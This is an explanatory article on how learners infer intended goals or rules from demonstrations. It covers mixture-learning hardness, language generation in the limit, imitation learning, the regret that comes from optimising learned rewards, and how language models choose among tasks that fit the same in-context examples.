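Most of these results concern *low-degree polynomials*, which are estimates made by multiplying together a limited number of data values at a time and adding the products. On many problems they do as well as the best known fast algorithms, so researchers take their failure on a problem as evidence, though not proof, that no fast algorithm can solve it. A general conjecture that such failure rules out fast algorithms was recently found to be false in its standard form.

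*Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) compares the squared separation needed, with and without a time limit, to cluster better than at random. When the number of people is the main constraint, the requirement without a time limit is about √(*dk* log *k*/*n*), where *n* is now the number of people. Low-degree methods need about √(*dk*²/*n*), up to a ceiling of about √*d*. Below that ceiling, with *k* = 100 goals, they need nearly five times as much squared separation as is required without a time limit.

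The gap is wider when there are more goals than measurements. Many fast methods rely on finding the directions in which the data spread out most, which can fail completely. Suppose people give two ratings and the centres of four goals lie at the four main points of a compass. The data then spread equally in every direction, as they would with a single goal, so the learner has to use fourth moments to detect the four centres.

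*Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, October 2026) extended this idea to arrangements in which many more moments fail to reveal the goals. For these arrangements, low-degree methods need at least about *k*²*d*^(3/2) people when the separation is close to the √(log *k*) threshold.

*The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026) shows that randomly placed centres are hard too. Low-degree methods then need at least about *k*³ people, while a learner with unlimited time needs only about *dk*/log *k*. With *k* = 100 goals and *d* = 10 measurements, these figures are about a million and 220 people, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

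Some fast methods work close to the threshold. Carpentier and Verzelen describe one, by Liu and Li (2022), that runs in polynomial time when the squared separation is slightly more than log *k*. But it needs a number of people equal to a large, unspecified power of *dk*, and that number grows as the separation approaches the threshold.

### When the noise isn't Gaussian

Real behaviour rarely follows a bell curve, and different kinds of noise can make the problem harder or easier. Qiao and colleagues extend their method to other distributions with a single measurement per person. For Laplace noise, the running time is only about *k*³/Δ⁵, because the distribution's sharp peak still marks its centre after mixing. Halving the gap Δ then multiplies the running time by 32, whatever the number of goals *k*.

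The problem is harder if the learner doesn't know the shape of each component. People who share a goal may pursue it in different ways, so their behaviour may not cluster around a single centre. Aragam and Tai (2022), in *Tight Bounds on the Hardness of Learning Simple Nonparametric Mixtures*, study just two components with Gaussian noise, where each component's centres can be spread arbitrarily over its own interval. Learning the two components to within ε takes about (1/ε)^(log log(1/ε)) points, up to a constant in the exponent. This grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε, even if the intervals stay a constant distance apart and the learner knows where they are.

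### Learning the goals or choosing among them

The threshold applies to a learner that has to discover the goals. If the learner already has a list of them and only needs to work out which one a person has, it doesn't matter that a similar-looking mixture with different centres exists.

With 20 known centres, the learner can average a person's ratings and pick the nearest centre. If the smallest gap between centres is half the noise, 125 demonstrations are enough to keep the chance of error to 5% or less. If the gap is a tenth of the noise, 3,115 are enough. For unknown centres, Kwon and Caramanis's theorem requires more than 196,000 and 4.9 million demonstrations respectively. Much of that difference comes from the loose constant in their proof, so it exaggerates how many more demonstrations are needed when the goals are unknown.

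Chen and colleagues consider environments in which any *N* steps are certain to reveal which one the learner is in, provided it knows all the possible environments in advance. A learner without that knowledge needs episodes of about 2*N* steps. When episodes are *m* steps shorter than that, some cases with only *m* environments take on the order of *A*^(*m*−1) episodes, where *A* is the number of actions. With four actions and *m* = 20, that is about 275 billion episodes.

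If someone's actual goal is not on the list, however, more demonstrations will only make the learner more confident in the nearest goal that is.

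## Must a learner identify the goal to behave as intended?

A learner can behave well without knowing the goal. One that adopts the outdoor rule by mistake still labels 98% of the sentences in the lopsided source correctly. If the most serious mistake causes a loss of *L*, a neighbour with disagreement rate *p* causes an average loss of at most *pL* per sentence, as long as the sentences keep coming from the same source.

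This bound makes leftover neighbours less worrying. With a sorter who never errs, a neighbour survives *n* demonstrations with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the learner adopts it whenever it survives, the expected loss per sentence is at most

$$p(1-p)^n L.$$

The demonstrations usually rule out the neighbour when *p* is large, and a neighbour that remains does little harm when *p* is small. The expected loss is greatest when *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). After 299 demonstrations, that is one sentence in 300, and the expected loss is only about 0.12% of *L*.

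A learner that only has to match a mixture's overall distribution can take a similar shortcut, however close together the goals are. Ashtiani, Harvey and colleagues (2019) prove in *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures* that about *kd*²/ε² points are necessary and sufficient to match a mixture of *k* Gaussians in *d* dimensions to within a total variation distance of ε. If the errors in different ratings are independent, as in the ratings example, about *kd*/ε² points are enough. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

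With a noise level of 10, it takes about 520,000 people to distinguish the population with centres at 0, 4 and 5 from the one with centres at 1, 2 and 6. But the probability of any event differs by at most about 0.14 percentage points between the two populations, so either one predicts the next rating well.

The proof uses compression, in which a few well-chosen data points and a short string of bits are enough to rebuild the distribution approximately. The learner can therefore list every distribution that its data could encode and test which one fits best. The length of this list makes the running time exponential in both *k* and *d*.

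A learner that has only the overall distribution can imitate a random member of the office, but not a particular one. In the divided office, it would put an X on 70% of the sentences about ducks in museums. The finished pile would have the right proportion of Xs, but someone who wanted the animal rule would get the wrong letter on 30% of those sentences.

### Writing new examples without knowing the rule

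By Gold's theorem, some sets of rules cannot be identified from the X pile alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep Gold's setting but instead require the learner to write, after each sentence, a new one that belongs in the pile. They prove that one algorithm eventually writes only valid new sentences for any countable list of infinite languages (a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

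Suppose sentences can have any length, and the candidate rules are "X if the sentence mentions at least one and at most *k* animals", for every *k*, plus the animal rule with no limit. As with the length rules, no learner can identify the right rule from the X pile, but a learner can easily write new valid sentences. If the most animals mentioned in any sentence so far is three, any sentence that mentions one to three animals is valid under every rule that still fits the pile.

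The candidates that fit the examples so far may have no new sentence in common. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which each language is an endless arithmetic progression plus a finite set of stray numbers. Everything the learner has seen so far might be strays, so it can't be certain of any new number. It can still take the two largest numbers it has seen and continue with the same gap, answering 180 after 120 and 150. Once all the strays have appeared and the two largest numbers come from the progression, every further answer is correct.

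The general algorithm goes through the numbered list of languages. At step *t*:

- It takes the first *t* languages and discards any that lack a sentence it has seen.
- It keeps a surviving language only if every surviving language before it on the list contains it. The languages it keeps form a chain, each inside the one before.
- It writes a new sentence from the last language in the chain, which is the smallest.

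To see why this works, suppose the true language is number 50. Each of the first 49 languages either contains the whole true language or lacks at least one of its sentences. Each language that lacks a sentence drops out once that sentence appears in the pile. Every earlier language that remains then contains the true language, so the true language joins the chain and stays there. Anything later in the chain is a subset of the true language, so the learner's new sentences are valid. The learner can't determine when it has reached this point or which language in the chain is the true one.

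A simpler method is to generate from the first language that fits the examples. This can fail because, if that language is too large, no valid example will ever contradict it.

With a finite list of candidate languages, a learner can behave as intended after seeing a number of different examples fixed in advance. No such number guarantees that it can identify the language, even with only two candidates. If one language contains all strings and the other only strings of even length, any number of even-length examples fits both.

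Generation is easier partly because a writer can avoid difficult cases. Someone who only has to write more X sentences can keep writing about ducks in canyons, but labelling "The duck is in the museum" requires choosing between the rules. The theorem also puts no limit on how many invalid sentences the learner writes before it starts writing only valid ones.

### The price in breadth

Because the algorithm keeps moving to smaller languages, its output can become very narrow. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, imagine an English generator that only produces sentences calling something good, very good, very very good and so on. Its sentences are all valid, but they cover almost none of the language.

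Requiring full coverage brings back the difficulty of identification. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, consider generators for which one can check whether a given sentence is a possible output, including any that write one word or symbol at a time. If such a generator could eventually produce every unseen sentence of the language and nothing else, the learner could use these checks to identify the language. So if identification is impossible, full coverage without errors is impossible too for these generators. Adding the Y pile, which provides negative examples, makes full coverage possible for every countable list.

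Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that no learner can meet even a weaker requirement for some lists, where the examples seen so far and the learner's own earlier output also count towards coverage.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, give an algorithm that always covers at least half of the language, measured over longer and longer initial stretches of a fixed ordering of its sentences. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more, even if it knows the language, because an opponent can reveal about half of the sentences before the algorithm produces them. Cai and colleagues raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, by letting the algorithm choose at random against an opponent who can't react to its choices.

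The examples needn't cover the whole language either. Suppose each candidate language contains every whole number except one, the true language leaves out 7, and the learner sees only even numbers. Every candidate except the true one contains 7, and the data don't identify the true one. The learner can still avoid 7 by writing only numbers contained in all of the first *k* candidates consistent with the examples so far, and gradually increasing *k*. Kleinberg and Wei prove that overlaps of this kind work for every countable list of candidates.

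A learner can cover half of a language and still leave large gaps, such as a topic it never writes about. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore require good coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language. For some lists of possible languages, the best coverage that can be guaranteed is then zero. If the sentences vary along two or more dimensions, a single best generator may not exist either, because doing as well as possible on one language can mean doing worse on another. The designer then has to decide which language matters most.

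### Copying behaviour

The aim of *imitation learning* is to perform as well as the demonstrator. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, doesn't infer a goal. The learner predicts what the demonstrator would do in a given situation and does it. Skalse points out that if a learner infers a person's preferences only to help it imitate that person, the inferred preferences don't need to be the real ones.

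*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* bounds how much less reward a learner can earn than the demonstrator it copies. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is on a known list, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner copies the listed policy that makes the demonstrations most likely. For any reward function, the learner's average reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the total variation distance between their behaviours. With 1,000 policies on the list, the paper's bounds imply that about 636,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 0.01 with 95% probability. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, about 6,360 are enough.

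Acting on an inferred goal can be much worse than copying, even if the goal fits every demonstration. In one of the paper's examples, the demonstrator answers every question with 0. One candidate goal accepts only 0, and the other accepts 0 or 1. Both fit any number of demonstrations, but a learner that adopts the second might answer 1 to every new question and always be wrong. The bound of *pL* doesn't help, because the second goal doesn't determine which answer to give.

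Copying has its own problem in tasks with many steps, because one mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover. In a 100-step task, a copier with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step spends an average of one step in error if it recovers immediately, but about 37 if it never recovers. In the standard analysis of behaviour cloning, the total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this in general, even if it can query the expert.

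*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives conditions under which the learner's reward shortfall grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. The learner must use one policy throughout the task and minimise the *logarithmic loss*, which heavily penalises any policy that gives the expert's choice a very low probability. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the shortfall once rewards were adjusted for length.

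Their analysis compares whole trajectories instead of single steps, so a policy that differs from the intended one at only a few steps can still count as very different. In the dashboard example, "brake when the brake light is on" disagrees with the driver in very few video frames, but in every drive where the driver brakes. A learner that judges whole drives could therefore rule it out quickly, as long as the driver's real policy is one of its candidates.

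### When the inputs change

The bound of *pL* holds only while the inputs come from the same source as the demonstrations. After a change, the disagreement rate among the new inputs, *p*′, determines the loss. If no input is more than *C* times as common as it was in the demonstrations, then

$$p'\le Cp.$$

Suppose someone trains a learner on the lopsided source and then uses it on sentences where subject and place vary independently, as in AmbiBench. Animals indoors and people outdoors each go from 1% of sentences to 25%, so *C* is 25. The disagreement rate rises from 2% to 50%, and a learner that was right 98% of the time is now wrong half the time. For a neighbour with *p* = 1%, a 50-fold increase in the separating cases would also raise the rate to 50%. If the new inputs include something that the demonstrations never did, *C* is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error rate.

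The learner can also cause the shift by optimising a reward it has inferred. Suppose it learns to score sentences from the lopsided source, but its score actually counts outdoor places. The score looks almost perfect on the demonstrations because the two rules disagree on only 2% of them. But if someone asks for the highest-scoring sentence, the learner will fill it with canyons and meadows and have no reason to include an animal. It could get every sentence it writes wrong.

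Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, including Skalse, described this danger in a 2024 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They show that a learned reward can have a low error in training and still lead to high *regret*, which is the reward lost compared with the best available behaviour.

A learner can infer a reward with a very small average error and still choose badly, even when it makes only one choice. Suppose the best option has a reward of 0.9, and a worthless option with a reward of 0 makes up 0.1% of the data. If the inferred reward is correct except that it gives the worthless option a 1, its average error on the data is only 0.001. A learner that maximises this reward always chooses the worthless option, for a regret of 0.9. If the worthless option is rarer in the data, the average error is even smaller, but the regret is still 0.9.

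A low error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every option well. Let ε be the average error, and suppose every option makes up at least a share *c* of the data. The errors on the chosen option and the best option can't add up to more than ε/*c*, so

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{c}.$$

With 1,000 equally common options, an average error of 0.00005 keeps regret to 5%. If each option is a route with 20 left or right turns, there are about a million routes, and the average error has to be about a thousand times smaller to give the same limit. A learner that can work out the reward for each turn separately may need less precision, but only if a route's reward is the sum of the rewards for its turns.

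An optimiser searches for options with high inferred reward, so it tends to favour any option that the inferred reward overrates. The largest errors are often where the data are sparsest. A copier doesn't search for high scores, so it is less likely to leave the familiar cases.

### Acting while several goals remain

If an action is acceptable under every goal that fits the demonstrations, the learner can safely take it; otherwise, it needs a way to choose between the conflicting goals.

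*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* proposes a voting method for questions that may have several correct answers. Each candidate goal starts with one vote, and the learner gives the answer with the most votes. The learner then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator, though its own answer may also be correct even if it is different. It removes every goal under which the demonstrated answer is wrong, and doubles the votes of every remaining goal under which its own answer is wrong.

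The total number of votes never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as many votes as the demonstrated one. The true goal's votes double every time the learner makes a mistake, so after *M* mistakes it has 2^*M* votes, and this can't exceed the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, even though nobody tells it that an answer was wrong. A learner that takes an ordinary majority vote among the surviving goals can make hundreds of mistakes.

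This guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, so it still applies if the inputs change. But the demonstrator has to keep giving correct answers after the change.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, aim for a policy that does as well as a possibly imperfect demonstrator, to within ε, under every candidate reward at once. If the learner gives one answer per question, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε². If it gives two and only the better one counts, the number grows as 1/ε.

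Suppose only one of two possible answers is good, and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. A learner that gives one answer needs thousands of demonstrations to detect this slight preference, while a learner that gives both needs none. With 1,000 candidate rewards, 8,023 demonstrations are enough, by the paper's bound, for an ε of 1% with 95% probability. But someone must be able to recognise the better answer, and the questions must come from the same source as before.

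*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers a learner that has to act in a new environment with no further demonstrations. Suppose a robot always went to a kitchen that contained a charger, so the learner can't tell whether the kitchen or the charger was the goal. In a new building, the main kitchen and charger are in different places, but an annex has a small kitchen and a slow charger. Reaching the right place gives a reward of 10, going to the annex gives 6 under either goal, and asking the person first reduces the reward by 2.

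| Action | Loss if the goal is the charger | Loss if the goal is the kitchen | Average loss at even odds | Average loss if the charger is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Go to the kitchen | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go to the annex | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then go | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Many existing methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward and optimise it, which works only if that reward happens to be a good choice. A learner that can't ask could instead minimise its worst possible loss by going to the annex. Lazzati and Metelli object that this approach can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute.

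They prefer to minimise the average loss, which is equivalent to optimising the average of the compatible rewards, their *centroid*. The best achievable total under each reward doesn't depend on what the learner does, so minimising the average loss means maximising the average total. A policy's total is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average total equals its total under the average reward.

The answer depends on the weights and on the scale of the rewards. An optimal demonstrator would behave the same way if reaching the kitchen were worth 1,000 instead of 10. But going to the charger would then have an average loss of 100 even if the charger were 90% likely to be the goal, so the learner would go to the kitchen. Minimising the worst loss has the same weakness, so both methods need a limit on how large rewards can be.

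Giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits favours some policies, because they are optimal for many more of those rewards than others are. For optimal demonstrators, Lazzati and Metelli adjust the limits so that every deterministic policy is equally likely in advance. They derive a formula for the centroid and show how to estimate it from demonstrations. The learner must still know how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward, and treating all policies as equally likely is itself an assumption about what people want.

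Deferring to the person avoids choosing weights. In the robot example, asking is better than going straight to the charger unless the learner is more than 80% sure that the charger is the goal. The learner can ask fewer questions by deferring only when no action satisfies every remaining candidate goal. If the person always answers correctly, each answer then rules out at least one goal, so a learner with *N* candidates asks at most *N* − 1 questions and makes no mistakes.

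Asking works only if the person can answer in time, so a self-driving car can't ask a passenger whether to brake for a pedestrian. A learner may also fail to ask if the goals it considers don't include the true one.

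## How do language models choose when examples fit several tasks?

Given a few labelled sentences in its prompt, a language model usually writes the next letter rather than a question about which rule the user had in mind. When the sentences fit both the animal rule and the outdoor rule, something else must determine the choice. One popular theory is that it is determined by *pretraining*, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text.

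### The prompt as evidence about a known task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats pretraining text as a mixture in which each document has a hidden *concept*, such as "encyclopedia biography", that affects its wording throughout. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept, and it can do the same with a prompt. If the prompt pairs a few famous names with nationalities, the biography concept makes another nationality the likely word after the next name.

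In this theory, the model's answer is an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concepts}}p(\text{answer}\mid\text{concept, prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

Each example raises the probability of the tasks that fit it. Once one task has nearly all the probability, the model behaves as if it had selected that task.

A prompt is an odd document, though. Real biographies go on to the person's occupation, not to another person's name. Every join between two examples is unlikely text, and it may be less unlikely under the wrong concept than under the right one. Xie and colleagues therefore require each example to provide more evidence than the joins can distort:

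$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here θ\* is the intended concept, θ is another concept, and each example has *k* tokens (words or pieces of words). KL*ⱼ* is the average evidence for θ\* over θ from the *j*th token, given the tokens before it. The two terms on the right are upper bounds on the distortion from an example's unusual start and from the separator between examples, such as a line break. If this *distinguishability condition* holds for every other concept, the model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples goes to infinity.

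Near neighbours easily fail this condition. When *p* = 10% and the sorter writes the intended letter 90% of the time, a sentence provides on average only 0.18 nats (units of evidence on the natural-log scale) in favour of the animal rule over the outdoor rule. In the theory, an unseen state produces each token and then gives way to another state. The start term is at least the natural logarithm of the number of states, so with ten states it is at least 2.3 nats. The 0.18 nats is therefore far too little, unless line breaks happen to favour the intended concept.

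A model may still learn the task when the condition fails. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining error then shrinks as examples get longer, because concepts that are hard to distinguish predict similar text. But this guarantees little about label accuracy. One version of the result averages the error over every position from the second token onwards, so a model given ten-token examples could get every label wrong and still have an average error of one in nine. The other version gives no useful bound if concepts can vary in a way that changes only the label.

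To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Models trained on text from only one concept could not learn from the examples, and models trained on all five failed on prompts from other concepts. They had learned to choose among known concepts, which takes far fewer demonstrations than discovering the goals from scratch.

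### A finite guarantee that leaves out near neighbours

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, give a guarantee for a finite number of examples. They allow almost any mixture of tasks and a model that has learned it imperfectly. Their main assumptions involve three constants:

- The text before and after a line break is nearly independent within each task. The constant *c*₁ is 1 if the independence is exact and smaller otherwise.
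- Every token always has a probability above *c*₂.
- Every task has a prior probability of at least *c*₃.

Under these assumptions, the number of examples needed grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the example length and log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. But Lemma 1, on which the result rests, also requires the KL divergence between the intended task and every other task to satisfy

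$$\mathrm{KL}>8\log\frac{1}{c_1c_2}.$$

With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, *c*₂ can't be more than 1/1,000, because the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence must therefore exceed 8 × ln 1,000, or about 55 nats per example. The sorting rules at *p* = 10% provide 0.18 nats, less than 1/300 of that. The main theorem, as printed, omits the factor of 8, although its proof uses the lemma. Without that factor, the threshold would still be 6.9 nats.

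The guarantee excludes every pair of tasks that have the same inputs and differ only in a one-token label, even two rules that require opposite letters on every sentence. Such a label provides the most evidence when the true rule makes it certain and the other rule gives it the lowest permitted probability. Even then, it provides less than log(1/*c*₂) nats, which is below both thresholds.

The guarantee is about recognising a task from its inputs. The lemma holds even with randomly flipped labels in the prompt, which would make it impossible to distinguish tasks that differ only in their labels. Wies and colleagues connect this with 2022 experiments by Min and colleagues, in which random labels barely reduced accuracy. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

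Labels can matter a lot in other tests. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) keeps the inputs, the labels and their order fixed but changes which class gets which label. The three models tested follow the pattern in the examples, but less so when the researchers break the pairing between inputs and labels. When several tasks fit the same inputs, a model has to use this pairing to choose among them.

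### When the neighbour starts ahead

If the joins between examples do no harm, the ordinary rules of evidence apply, and the prior odds can be included in the count. Suppose pretraining has made the outdoor rule 100 times as likely as the animal rule, perhaps because people sort text by setting more often than by species. The user wants the animal rule. At *p* = 10%, with the demonstrator right 90% of the time, the average log-odds in favour of the animal rule after *n* demonstrations are

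$$-\ln 100+0.176\,n.$$

The two rules are equally likely after about 26 demonstrations. It takes about 43 to reach odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

| How much likelier the neighbour is at the start | Even odds, *p* = 10% | 95% confidence, *p* = 10% | Even odds, *p* = 1% | 95% confidence, *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0 | 17 | 0 | 168 |
| 100 times | 26 | 43 | 262 | 429 |
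| 10,000 times | 52 | 69 | 524 | 691 |
| 1,000,000 times | 79 | 95 | 786 | 953 |

Each further factor of 100 in the prior odds against the intended task requires the same number of additional demonstrations. A small disagreement rate can therefore be a bigger obstacle than a strong prior. An ideal learner needs fewer demonstrations to overcome odds of a million to one at a disagreement rate of *p* = 10% than to become 95% confident from even odds at *p* = 1%.

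These are averages, and individual prompts vary widely. When the odds are 100 to 1 against the animal rule, a lead of three separating sentences gives it a probability of only 88%, so it needs a lead of four to reach 95%. A prompt with 43 random demonstrations provides a lead that large about 47% of the time. The learner needs about 105 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of becoming 95% confident.

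A user who wants the outdoor rule may not need any separating examples, which is one reason short prompts so often work.

### Do language models weigh evidence this way?

The best evidence for the theory comes from small models trained on artificial tasks. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mixtures with varying numbers of tasks. In one setting, each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls, and the model predicts the next ball from the draws so far.

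The researchers compare the models with two ideal learners. The *memorising* learner assumes that the urn is one of those in the training data. The *generalising* learner assumes that it could be any urn from the distribution they sampled to get the training urns. Suppose the training data contain just two urns, with 70% and 30% red balls, and the model now sees 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorising learner becomes almost certain that it has the first urn, with odds of about 23 million to one, and gives the next ball a 70% chance of being red. The generalising learner, if it starts by considering all proportions equally likely, gives it a chance of about 60%.

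The transformers usually behaved like one of these learners or a blend of the two. They memorised when trained on few tasks and generalised when trained on more, although longer training could push them back towards memorising. A formula with three fitted constants predicted their outputs closely, with an *R*² of 0.97 (1 would be perfect) on tasks of fitting a line to noisy data.

If a pretrained language model behaves like the memorising learner and has not learned the user's rule, it will apply the nearest rule it has learned. A model that behaves like the generalising learner can also infer unfamiliar rules from the examples.

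Tests on large pretrained models have been less favourable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the *martingale property*, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n}).$$

After *n* observations, the prediction for the next one must be the same as the prediction for a later one. Suppose a model is given ten labelled sentences and assigns a 60% chance that "The duck is in the museum" is labelled X. It then generates 20 more labelled sentences and predicts the duck sentence's label again. The chance of an X may rise or fall in a single run, but it must average 60% over many runs, because the generated sentences contain no new information.

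Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using artificial data from simple known sources. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but their predictions drifted on longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would. The paper concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The order of the examples can also affect accuracy, although a learner that treats the demonstrations as independent would ignore order. When Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four examples, the accuracy of their small model changed by 10 to 40 percentage points.

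*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's total prediction error can still stay close to that of a Bayesian learner. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an approximation, but it gives only weak assurance that a model will distinguish the intended task from a near neighbour. At *p* = 10%, a model that always predicts from the outdoor rule incurs only 0.18 nats more loss per demonstration than one that uses the animal rule, and it could stay that close indefinitely without ever switching rules.

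The disagreement is partly about what counts as Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that this depends on the assumptions one attributes to the learner, since a generalising model is ideal for the wider set of tasks but not for the ones it was trained on. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that if the martingale property holds, one can treat the model as having beliefs about a hidden task even though nobody gave it a list of tasks. If it doesn't hold, a statement like "the model thinks the animal rule is 80% likely" may not have a precise meaning.

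### Two possible tasks and twenty examples

AmbiBench allows a direct comparison with an ideal learner. In the experiment on learning from examples, Tamkin and colleagues hid the name of the relevant category and showed 20 sentences one at a time. The model or person predicted the letter for each sentence, then saw the correct one. Each model received 720 sequences, and 96 people received one each.

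The ideal learner in the paper guesses until the examples determine the rule and makes no mistakes afterwards. At first, it doesn't know which feature matters or which letter goes with it. The first example shows which letter would go with each feature, and each later example has a 50% chance of showing which feature matters. After five examples, the rule is still undetermined only one time in 16, so the learner is right 97% of the time. It could do slightly better by not guessing on sentences where both possible rules require the same letter.

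Neither the models nor the human participants came close to this standard. The best model, text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with human feedback, did better than the participants. Size alone didn't explain the results, since among models trained without human feedback, one with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) did better than one with 175 billion.

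Twenty examples were more than enough to identify the rule, since they fail to do so in only about one in 500,000 sequences. With the lopsided source, where the rules disagree on 2% of sentences instead of half, 20 examples would fail to identify the rule 67% of the time. AmbiBench therefore tests whether a learner notices plentiful evidence, and a good score doesn't show that the learner can exclude near neighbours.

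The researchers also improved the 175-billion-parameter model by training it further on just 272 sequences in which two features varied. These came from four of the tasks, and the model was tested on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. A control model trained on similar sequences in which only one feature varied didn't improve, so the model evidently needed practice at working out which of two features mattered, not just practice with the format.

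Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more practical case, giving text-davinci-002 two example commands that create online storage for an employee. In both, the employee had a Japanese name and the data centre was in Japan. For a new employee, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes switched to another, far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example with a name of the same origin as the new employee's, it almost always kept the Japanese location. In a long command, a user might never have noticed that the location was ambiguous.

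People bring their own priors to ambiguous examples. In a separate test with two such examples and no named category, participants always gave the right answer when the intended feature was negation, as in "is not", because their first guess matched what the experimenters had in mind. The models showed no preference for negation.

### Which feature wins a tie?

AmbiBench uses very simple sentences. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses real text to study examples that fit several tasks. In one of its prompts, every example labelled 1 is a positive film review and every example labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review. The label could depend on the sentiment or the subject, and only a test on reviews where the two conflict, such as positive restaurant reviews, shows which one the model uses.

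In one study, researchers gave two GPT-3 models, the original davinci and text-davinci-002, 16 examples whose labels fit either of two features. They then tested the models on 1,200 items for which the two features required different labels. Both models were much more likely to label by sentiment than by features such as length or punctuation. For online comments, neither model showed a clear tendency to label by toxicity or by the alternative features.

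In tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to use shallow features like shared words. Text-davinci-002 tended to use the relationship between the texts' meanings, possibly because its further training had included similar tasks.

Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the less favoured feature. Before these attempts, text-davinci-002 followed that feature on 30.5% of test items, averaged over all tasks.

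| Change to the prompt | Items on which text-davinci-002 used the intended feature |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Replace half of the examples with separating ones | 51.6% |
| Add an instruction that names the feature | 54.7% |
| Use meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| Explain each example in terms of the feature | 64.3% |

The second row is hard to reconcile with a learner that trusts the labels. For an ideal learner that assumes 10% of labels are wrong, eight separating examples multiply the odds in favour of the intended feature by 9⁸, or about 43 million. Yet the model followed that feature only about half the time. Its prior might have favoured the other feature extremely strongly, or it might have treated the labels as unreliable. If a learner assumes 40% of labels are wrong, each separating example multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and eight multiply them by about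 26. The model also might not have combined the evidence in anything like this way. One accuracy figure can't distinguish these explanations, so it's easy to make the Bayesian theory fit after the fact.

The results also varied a lot by feature. When text-davinci-002 was meant to sort sentence pairs by whether they came from government documents or fiction, eight separating examples raised its use of that feature from 28.7% to 66.0%, and meaningful labels raised it to 95.5%. When the intended feature was the presence of words like "not", eight separating examples raised the figure only from 34.7% to 35.4%. An explicit instruction raised it to 63.4%, although the wording of an instruction can be ambiguous too.

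Newer models also benefit from examples that help distinguish one rule from another. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts with two, four or eight examples that either fit several rules or point more clearly to a single rule. Two models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, were more accurate with the clearer examples, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

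### Right answers, wrong rules

Models can't always say which rule they have chosen. Tamkin and colleagues asked them after 20 AmbiBench examples. The models could sometimes name the category when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled with the others, even though they predicted the letters well.

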